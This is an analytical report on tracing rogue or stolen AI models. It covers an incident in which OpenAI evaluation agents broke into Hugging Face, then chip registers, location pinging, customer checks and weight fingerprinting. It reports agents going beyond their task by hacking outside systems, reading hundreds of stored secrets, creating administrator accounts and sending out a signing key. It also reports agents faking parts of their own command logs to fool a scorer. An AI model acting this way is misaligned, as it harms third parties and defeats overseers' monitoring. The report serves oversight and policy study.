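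OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. These monitors are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

This claim is about the system running in August, after OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. A detector should do well on a case its designers have just studied. The monitors OpenAI had in July didn't cover these tests. An OpenAI employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that evaluations ran on a separate system that the company didn't monitor by default.

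Even so, the claim is believable, because the agents were open in their reasoning. One that refused to join in called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". An alarm around 10 July could have cut the delay from 11 days to one or two, but only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call in June.

### Stopping the models, and finding one more

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

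By the next day OpenAI had blocked the evaluation from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work using the internal research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its original announcement that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

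On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too.

OpenAI describes this checkpoint only as "low-traffic", and there is no sign that it took part in the attack. But it was found six days after the report that everything in the family was off, even though OpenAI was searching its own machines with help from outside experts. Most likely, responders had no complete, up-to-date list of the family's checkpoints and where each one was running, or they may have had a list and failed to work through it. The low traffic may also have delayed the discovery, since a search that starts with the busiest jobs reaches low-traffic copies last.

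With a full inventory of its weights, OpenAI could have checked that each entry was shut down instead of relying on reports that the shutdown was complete. If a cooperative developer can overlook a checkpoint in its own data centres, counting copies on other people's machines will be much harder.

Turning off the right model wouldn't have been enough, because on 19 July a different internal model, in a separate test, came across key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to find the agents and everything they had left behind that another model could use, a problem police don't usually have after arresting a driver.

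### Did any weights leave?

OpenAI's report describes no model weights leaving its network, but it doesn't explicitly state that none did. The agents did take source code, credentials and private data from Hugging Face, and they sent a signing key from OpenAI's systems to an outside site.

After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them. These precautions were sensible after an intruder had read hundreds of secrets, so they aren't evidence of a leak.

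The weights probably stayed where they were, because the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and a copy of the model on someone else's computer wouldn't have helped with that. An explicit statement from OpenAI would still be better than this inference, because if a copy did leave, the shutdown on 23 July may not have stopped it.

### What outside reviewers couldn't check

The METR and Redwood review couldn't settle that question. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The reviewers therefore didn't check how OpenAI made the link on 20 July or whether its shutdown was complete. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working as an adviser to OpenAI.

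Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the reviewers examined were missing a small amount of activity. In about 7% of them, an agent had successfully faked part of the record of its own commands. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating. All the fakes the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The reviewers also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Police tracing a car don't have this problem, because the car can't change the vehicle register.

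There was also far too much material for people to read, so the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the specific prompt it gave the agents. This omission matters more for assigning blame than for tracing the intrusion, because without the prompt outsiders can't fully judge how far the agents departed from their instructions.

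### Were similar incidents traced faster?

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and had found all three of its break-ins by the next day. By then the April break-in was months old, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, when it came across a set of unscanned transcripts while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Measured from the break-in, the January incident took roughly seven months to trace, compared with 11 days for OpenAI.

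Meta then announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a mistake by Irregular, a testing contractor. Irregular had also supplied the evaluations in Anthropic's first three incidents. A shared contractor can spread the same mistake across several developers, but can also give investigators an obvious place to look next.

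The UK's AI Security Institute was faster to disclose. The unauthorised activity in its tests ran from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, and the institute had published its findings by 5 August. Google knew in July about three break-ins by its Gemini models, but Willison (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that it disclosed them only after the newspaper asked in September.

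None of these cases shows a victim tracing an agent without help from the agent's operator. Anthropic found its incidents in its own transcripts, and at least two of the victims would probably never have started an investigation. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but needed OpenAI to call before it could trace the attack to OpenAI's agents.

### What tracing achieved, and whether a register would have helped

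Both companies used interdiction before anyone traced the attack. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI began halting its tests on 19 July. Nobody connected the two investigations until 20 July, so tracing didn't stop the attack.

Tracing the intrusion to OpenAI's agents was still useful. The two companies could compare evidence, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, and outsiders had someone to hold to account. By late August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

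Nobody consulted a register, and it's hard to see how a register of AI chips would have helped. Hugging Face saw only commands arriving through public web services and other people's accounts, not the chips running the agents. Customer records wouldn't have named anyone either, because OpenAI was testing its own models.

A simpler arrangement might have worked better. A victim could send the hostnames and accounts found in its logs to the main AI developers and ask each to search its own records. Hugging Face could perhaps have done this by 16 July, and OpenAI would then have had more specific details to search for than those in a news story about an unknown attacker.

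That still depends on the developer answering honestly. Booth reports that California's and New York's AI safety laws require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By that account, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the intrusion. A less forthcoming operator could have replaced the credentials, deleted the files and said nothing. Hugging Face would then have had only a hostname that might have led to OpenAI, which a more careful operator wouldn't have left behind.

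## Registering AI chips and the people who rent them

A register of AI chips could help an investigator who suspects that a stolen or escaped model is running find out which data centres could hold it, though it would not have helped Hugging Face. A single vehicle register covers both the car and the person responsible for it, but compute would need two sets of records, one for chips and one for the people who rent them, because the company that owns a chip often rents it to somebody else.

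A chip record would contain at least a serial number, the owner, the site where the chip should be, and every transfer to a new owner or site. A customer record would show who rented which machines and when. If both were complete and accurate, an investigator could get this far:

| Starting point | What the records would give | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's serial number | Its owner, its site and its earlier owners | What it is running |
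| The address of a data centre | The chips there and the company that owns them | What each customer is doing with them |
| A rented machine involved in an attack | The customer's account and name | Whether the name is genuine |
| A copy of a stolen model's weights | Nothing | Where other copies are running |

American officials are far from having such records. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

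Later sales are the difficult part of registering chips. New Zealand's vehicle register loses track of a car when the seller reports the sale without naming the buyer, and a chip register could fail the same way. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

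### How chips go missing

Most of the evidence on missing chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge supercomputers. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund defends chip tracking, uses an older estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024 alone. If both figures are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but they may come from different methods. CSET calls it indisputable that smugglers are diverting chips, but says the exact volume is unknown.

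Smugglers usually buy the chips legally in another country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained the method to Transformer, a publication that covers AI (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, 2025). A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted chips also reached China through purchases by universities. AI Frontiers, citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

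In the largest of these cases, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news article *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That would be about 50,000 to 70,000 chips at the average price implied by the 2024 estimate. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation by prosecutors and not a court finding.

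A register that recorded only the first sale would do little about shell companies. An entry could be correct when the chips left the United States, but a year later lead to a company with no staff and no chips. By contrast, a car's registered owner usually still exists when the police visit. The chip register therefore needs regular checks that each chip is still at its recorded location.

### Timing the reply

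Inspectors can visit a data centre and read serial numbers, but visits are expensive and the number of chips keeps growing. The main alternative is to verify a chip's location with timed signals, sometimes called pinging. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km in total. It had to go out and come back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server:

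maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is normally much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment delays messages. Each millisecond the chip spends processing also adds 100 km to the limit. A cautious inspector might also allow for a radio link, since radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. From the same 10 milliseconds, the inspector could then conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km.

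Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a reply from them in 2 milliseconds. At the speed signals travel through fibre, the chips must be within 200 km of the server. If somebody had moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the replies but couldn't speed them up, and so couldn't make distant chips look close. With several landmark servers, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chips must be where the circles overlap.

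CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but Transformer notes that its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls.

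The timing doesn't show where a chip is if another computer can answer in its place. A smuggler could leave a cheap machine in Kuala Lumpur to reply to every ping while the real chips ran in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The landmark server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The machine in Kuala Lumpur can't produce the signature without the key. It could forward the number to the real chip, but then the reply would arrive too late.

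This works only as long as the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could put a copy in the machine in Kuala Lumpur, and the register would still show the chip at its registered location. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an adversary with enough resources could fake a chip's location. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would presumably be harder than relabelling boxes, but a smuggler with billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford to try.

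### When the chip doesn't answer

A prompt reply shows that a chip is near the right place, but a missing reply shows much less. The chip might be in China, switched off, in a repair shop or in a secure facility with no internet connection. Even if the new holder leaves it connected, a slow reply to the server in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't be enough to locate it.

This makes the check more like a nightly roll call than a tag. It identifies which chips officials should ask about, but someone then has to go and look. CSET therefore recommends backing pings with physical inspections, and expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could use location data to find stolen or missing chips, but this only works if the chips can still reply.

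American investigators have also used physical tags. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a copy of an August 2025 Reuters report, cites two people who said that officials had secretly put trackers only in shipments that were under investigation and that they thought likely to be diverted. A hidden tracker shows where the box goes even if the smuggler doesn't cooperate, which pinging can't do. But investigators have to choose the shipment in advance, much as police have to tag a car before it gets away, and the tracker may be separated from the chips once someone unpacks the box.

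### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced American chips abroad. As of 4 December 2026, it was still a bill. Reports about it are easy to misread because Congress has worked on several versions and no single vote has settled the matter.

Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to a July news item on Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page, the Senate's version would include it and two other bills on chip exports. In the House, Representative Bill Huizenga offered an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would add a section called "Chip Security" to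 what is apparently the defence bill. The amendment's official text does not show whether the House adopted it.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the final defence package was due within days. The Act is therefore likely to become law soon, but its exact wording could still matter a great deal.

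The Chip Security Act may not require pinging at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March committee version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be location verification, or a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days. Huizenga's amendment starts with an assessment of which mechanisms might work.

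Rehman, who says the post isn't deeply researched, rightly points out that if a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can borrow chips for the day or move the ones it shouldn't have. Audits need to be random or at very short notice, and the word "periodic" doesn't require that.

The bill is meant to track exports, which also limits its use for finding an AI model. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that an exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The committee text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would leave out chips that companies buy and use in the United States, where many of the models most worth stealing run.

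### Nvidia's position and its own tool

Nvidia designs most of these chips, and its public position on smuggling has changed. Transformer reports that in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

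Nvidia had worried that overseas customers would stop trusting chips that report their location. It also insisted that its products contain no kill switches or backdoors, which would let an outsider secretly disable or enter them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

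Foster's account became easier to believe on 30 November, when NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers to use its location software. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and NVIDIA says it already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses signal delays and operating data from the servers.

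The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. It doesn't cover some known smuggling routes, such as those through universities and pharmaceutical companies. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also gave no starting date and didn't say what happens to a customer who refuses.

Older chips are another gap. Researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, but according to an Nvidia statement reported by Voltgrid News, the signed self-reporting behind Fleet Intelligence works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Many of the chips smuggled in 2024 were probably older. And 100,000 is small next to the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in two years, although the two groups needn't overlap.

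CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers used for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, including those that later end up in China, and with Fleet Intelligence the customer under suspicion helps to operate the tool. The recommendation seems right to the extent that the register is for enforcement, since police don't normally ask drivers to certify their own number plates.

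### Checking who rents the chips

Renting chips, unlike smuggling them, doesn't require moving them. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, notes that some Chinese companies use the computing power without ever taking delivery of a chip. Anyone who wants to run a stolen model can do the same. If they rent machines in a well-run data centre in Singapore, every chip there will pass its location check.

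Know-your-customer checks are meant to cover this case. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and a similar rule for compute would make providers check a customer's name, company and perhaps the company's owners before renting out powerful machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

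Newer rules come from export controls. The Commerce Department released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, described in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). It appears to be the source of what Nvidia calls the "new remote access rules", which govern the use of chips over the internet. These took effect on 19 November, according to *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that they concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer basis in law.

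A separate Biden administration rule concerns chipmakers' customers. In August 2026 a member of the House asked the government to enforce it, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Checking who buys chips doesn't identify who later rents them, so this rule wouldn't replace checks by cloud providers.

A provider can comply with the export rules by establishing that a customer isn't Chinese or acting for a Chinese company, but an investigator looking for an escaped model needs to know who was using a particular machine at a particular time. A rule about China also doesn't cover most thieves and careless developers. Still, a provider that has to verify its customers under the export rules will have their names when an investigator needs them.

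### False names and hijacked accounts

Customer records can fail in much the same ways as number plates. If a customer signs up with a forged passport or a stolen identity, the record leads to nobody or to an uninvolved stranger. If the customer is a shell company, the name is real, but there may be nobody behind it by the time investigators ask. If the customer is a reseller, the provider knows only the reseller and has to rely on it to know its own customers. Queensland lets police send a notice to each person named by the previous recipient, and investigators might need a similar power for chains of cloud companies.

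A hijacked account is closer to a stolen car. The name and payment details are correct, but they belong to the victim, who may not know that someone else is using it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, so checking those people's identities more carefully would not have helped.

The provider has one advantage over police looking for a stolen car. It knows exactly which of its machines a hijacked account is using and can switch them off, even though it can't tell from the customer's name who hijacked the account. Cloud customers also pay by use, so an unexpectedly large bill may alert the victim to the theft. But the bill could come weeks later, and a small job may not stand out.

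Intruders are harder to find on machines outside commercial clouds. If an intruder takes over a server that a hospital or university owns, there is no cloud provider with a list of customers. The chip register would name the owner, who could switch the server off once someone had noticed the intruder, but it would not show that there was an intruder.

### What a provider can see

A register gives an investigator a building and a customer's name, but it doesn't show which model is running. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. At the same location, it could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or be part of a group of chips controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

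How much more the provider can find out depends on what it sells. If it offers a model that customers send questions to, it handles every question and answer and can log them. If it rents out bare machines, it sees less, but it still knows which account is using how many chips and for how long, how much data goes in and out, and where the customer logs in from. Operators also track each chip's power use and temperature, and CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that power patterns could reveal when a customer is training a model.

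Training a leading model is hard to hide from the provider, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Running a copied model is much harder to spot, because it uses only a few chips to answer requests, as many legitimate customers do. The provider could look inside the machine, but customers pay partly for the assurance that it won't. Some also use confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts the customer's data so that even the provider can't read it. This relies on the same kind of built-in key as the location check, so a single hardware feature can help officials verify where a chip is and also prevent the provider from seeing what it is doing.

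Researchers are trying to build tools that would verify what a chip is running without exposing the customer's data. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. It argues that if countries agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Finding one stolen model among thousands of ordinary jobs is arguably harder than checking that nobody is training at large scale. For now, an investigator who has reached the right building would have to look at the files on the machines or recognise the model by its answers.

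### How much compute a copy needs

A register helps only if the model has to run on chips that are in it. Memory gives a rough minimum, because the computer has to hold the weights while it uses them. Each weight commonly takes two bytes, and compression can reduce this to about half a byte at some cost in quality:

| Number of weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that could hold the compressed model |
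|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight H100 chips of 80 GB each |

The last row is an illustration, because the leading developers don't publish the size of their models. A model needs some working memory on top of its weights, but a single copy might still fit in one server the size of a large suitcase, a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train the model.

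If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right and each copy needs eight chips, those chips alone could run about 56,000 copies at once, assuming each has as much memory as an H100. Nobody would use them all for this, but a thief with access to one smuggled server wouldn't have to appear in any register.

Smaller models don't need such chips. Tests by Zhou and Freeman on cheap devices such as TV boxes suggest that small models may soon spread across hardware that no government is proposing to register. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Chip Security Act covers chips in two export-control categories for high-performance products. Most gaming cards and laptops fall outside categories like these. Extending the register to them would mean tracking hundreds of millions of devices, most of them in people's homes.

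Older data centre chips are somewhere in between. Owners bought them before any tracking requirement, and a chip that stays in the same rack may never go through the kind of transfer that the committee's text covers. These chips are slower than new ones, but a copy of an AI system can still run on them, and the lower speed might not matter to an agent planning a break-in over several weeks.

The register is therefore most useful against a thief or a model that needs a lot of compute, either to train a better model or to run thousands of copies quickly. These cases are among the most dangerous, so the register has some value. It is less useful against a single copy that only needs to keep running, because there are already too many unregistered places to run it.

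### Privacy, security and cost

Tracking chips intrudes less than following cars, because a ping shows only that a machine in an industrial building is still within 20 or 50 miles of where it was yesterday. CAIS Action Fund argues that chip operators already gather far more sensitive data, and that under the bill companies would keep the location records and go to the government only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET's proposal would weaken that second protection, since a central body would know where every chip should be. Central records would be easier to search, but leaving them with the companies would keep anyone from searching them all at once.

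Customer checks raise a stronger privacy objection. They apply to everyone who rents enough compute, including researchers and small companies that have done nothing wrong, and a provider's records could reveal a company's unannounced work. Limiting the checks to large rentals would spare most customers, but a copied model may need only one server, so a threshold high enough to protect privacy would probably exempt that rental too.

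The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that the location checks can use software and secure channels that Nvidia's chips already have, and that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch. This answers the claim that tracking needs a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the new software will be free of flaws, and one flaw could affect a very large number of chips.

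The register would also be a target for theft, because a model trying to copy itself has to find vulnerable computers with suitable chips, and a leaked list of which companies own those chips and where they are would make the search easier. A sensible design would leave network details out of the register and let investigators look up individual records without downloading the whole list.

The direct cost looks modest compared with a single alleged smuggling case worth $2.5 billion. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the software update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which presumably also reflects the inspectors and staff needed to follow up leads.

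Lost sales could cost much more. Trade associations fear that foreign buyers will avoid chips that send information to Americans, and Transformer notes that Chinese competitors such as Huawei could benefit. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because officials who can check where chips are may allow more exports to countries they would otherwise distrust. Neither side has much evidence yet. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds may provide some, since those customers will have to accept the software or buy their chips elsewhere.

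## Keeping track of model weights

Chip and customer records can lead an investigator to a data centre, but the investigator still has to work out whether a model running there is the missing one. With a car, police would look at the chassis number, which the manufacturer stamps into the metal and which stays put when a thief changes the plates. A weights file has no such number by default. A developer who wants to recognise a copy has to keep good records, mark the model in advance or compare the suspect model with the original:

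| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The developer's records | Where the authorised copies are and who could reach them | A copy nobody recorded |
| Hash or signature | The suspect file and a code supplied by the developer | The file is identical to the developer's | A change to a single number |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret questions, and a way to put them to the suspect model | The model comes from a marked copy | Heavy changes, or an operator who blocks the questions |
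| Derivation test | The original model, and the suspect's answers or weights | The two models are probably related | Heavy changes, or a chance resemblance |

### Counting the copies

An inventory lists every checkpoint, every copy and every machine that holds one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits developers of general-purpose AI who sign it to keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where they store the weights of unreleased models.

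An inventory of model weights gets long quickly, because training produces many checkpoints and each data centre that serves a model to customers needs its own copy. A critic's post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, uses the regions where Claude is sold to argue that Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, a complete inventory has to cover machines owned by three other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint even though it was searching only its own machines.

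A company also can't detect a theft from an inventory alone, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and every entry correct. The Code therefore pairs the registry with alerts that go off when anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. After an alert, investigators can use the inventory to identify which checkpoint the thief probably has, which machines held it and whose accounts could open it.

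### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from an entire file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whether the file is one sentence or a terabyte of weights. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that code.

This makes a hash very good at recognising an exact copy. A developer could give the hashes of its private checkpoints to a company that hosts models, which could then automatically check every upload against them. The host would learn nothing about the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. False alarms would almost never happen.

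To create a digital signature, the developer signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the developer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. This protects customers against downloading a tampered model, but it does little to stop a thief, because an ordinary computer will run a model whether or not it is signed.

A hash changes completely if a single weight goes from 0.1250 to 0.1251, or if the same weights are saved in a different file format. A thief can change the hash without trying to hide anything. Compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware changes nearly every weight, and training it further to remove its refusals can do the same. Hashes are worth checking first because the check is easy, but a missing match is very weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen.

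### Fingerprints planted before the theft

A planted fingerprint is closer to a chassis number. The developer trains the model to answer a few secret questions in ways that other models are unlikely to. An investigator who can talk to a suspect model then asks those questions and counts the expected answers.

This can work even on a damaged copy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten secret questions and that an unrelated model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the expected answer to each. If the thief's changes spoil four of the answers, the copy still gives the other six. If an unrelated model's answers to different questions are independent, its chance of giving six or more expected answers is about 1 in 5 billion. The developer can therefore tolerate a good deal of damage with little risk of accusing innocent people.

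The fingerprint still has to survive to that extent, and researchers now test it against many kinds of changes. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes tests on models with roughly 3 billion to 8 billion weights. These include further training on two public collections of instructions, pruning (removing parts of the network), compression to eight and then four bits per weight, and merging the marked model with another version of it in proportions from 10% to 90%. Other tests change only the operator's standing instructions, for example by telling the model to answer in English whatever the language of the question.

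These are changes an ordinary user might make. The further training uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief with a data centre could retrain the whole model for weeks, so surviving LoRA would be a fairly mild test of a fingerprint meant to catch that thief.

The developer also has to mark a checkpoint before anyone steals it, and it is most likely to neglect early checkpoints. Asking a secret question may make that question useless afterwards, since whoever runs the suspect model can read it and block it. The developer would want to keep some questions in reserve and deposit them with a third party beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing the fingerprint later.

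### Testing whether one model comes from another

If nobody planted a mark, investigators can compare the suspect model with the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that checks whether the two models' outputs agree more than those of unrelated models would.

For example (again with invented numbers), an investigator might give both models the same 1,000 unfinished sentences and compare the next word each produces. If unrelated models agree with the original on 40% of them and the suspect model agrees on 55%, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference, because with 1,000 sentences it would normally move the figure by only one or two percentage points.

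Testing more sentences reduces errors due to luck, but it doesn't help with two other kinds. A thief may have changed the model so much that it no longer resembles its parent. Or two companies may have built similar models independently, perhaps from much the same training text. A longer test would then only make the investigator more confident of a mistake. A model trained on another model's answers could presumably also look related to it, even though nobody copied any weights.

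*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods have no proven limit on false accusations. Its method returns a set of likely relatives instead of a yes or no for each model. In one test with 50 candidates, two of them true relatives, the set included the true relatives 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

That is a good result for a list of 50. It also implies 0.1 to 0.2 wrong names per test, or a roughly 0.2% to 0.4% chance of wrongly naming each of the 48 unrelated candidates. That rate is harmless when the list is short.

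Investigators who have a suspect model's weights can examine its internal calculations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) uses a method called TrFP to compare these calculations between models. Copies that had received further training scored close to 1 for similarity with their source, while two methods that compare the weights directly gave clearly lower scores for some of the same copies.

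A harder test started with Llama-2-7b, a published model with 7 billion weights. Researchers had cut parts out of it, trained the smaller model on more text, and then trained it on conversations. TrFP's scores stayed stable throughout. This is encouraging because a thief might make similar changes to a stolen model so that it is cheaper to run. But an investigator can run this test only after getting the suspect's files, from a seized disk or a cooperative hosting company, and by then most of the search is over.

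### A million models and ten stolen copies

An error rate that looks tiny in a research paper can be hopeless in a large search. As an invented example, suppose that hosting companies run a million models, ten of which are copies of a stolen one. A test catches 95% of the stolen copies, so it should find nine or ten. The number of false alarms depends on how often it accuses one of the other 999,990:

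| False-alarm rate | Stolen copies found | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9 or 10 | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 9 or 10 | About 1 | 90% |

At a rate of 0.1%, investigators would have to examine more than 100 models for each real copy. Most would belong to companies that had done nothing wrong and might not want outsiders looking at their work. Investigators would have to examine even more models at the rate in the top row, which is about the rate implied by the 50-candidate test.

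A false-alarm rate of one in a million is hard to achieve and hard to prove. If a test raises no false alarms on n unrelated models, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Demonstrating one in a million this way would take about three million unrelated models. Running a second test on everything the first one flags would help only if the two make different mistakes. Two tests that both measure how similar the models' answers are will probably wrongly flag the same unrelated models.

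Planted fingerprints are less prone to false alarms because the developer can choose questions that make a chance match extremely unlikely. With derivation tests, an investigator can reduce false alarms by searching fewer models. If server logs or customer records have narrowed the search to 50 models, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per model gives about a 1 in 20 chance of any false alarm. These tests are therefore much better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, and an investigator will usually need another lead first.

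### Catching the weights on the way out

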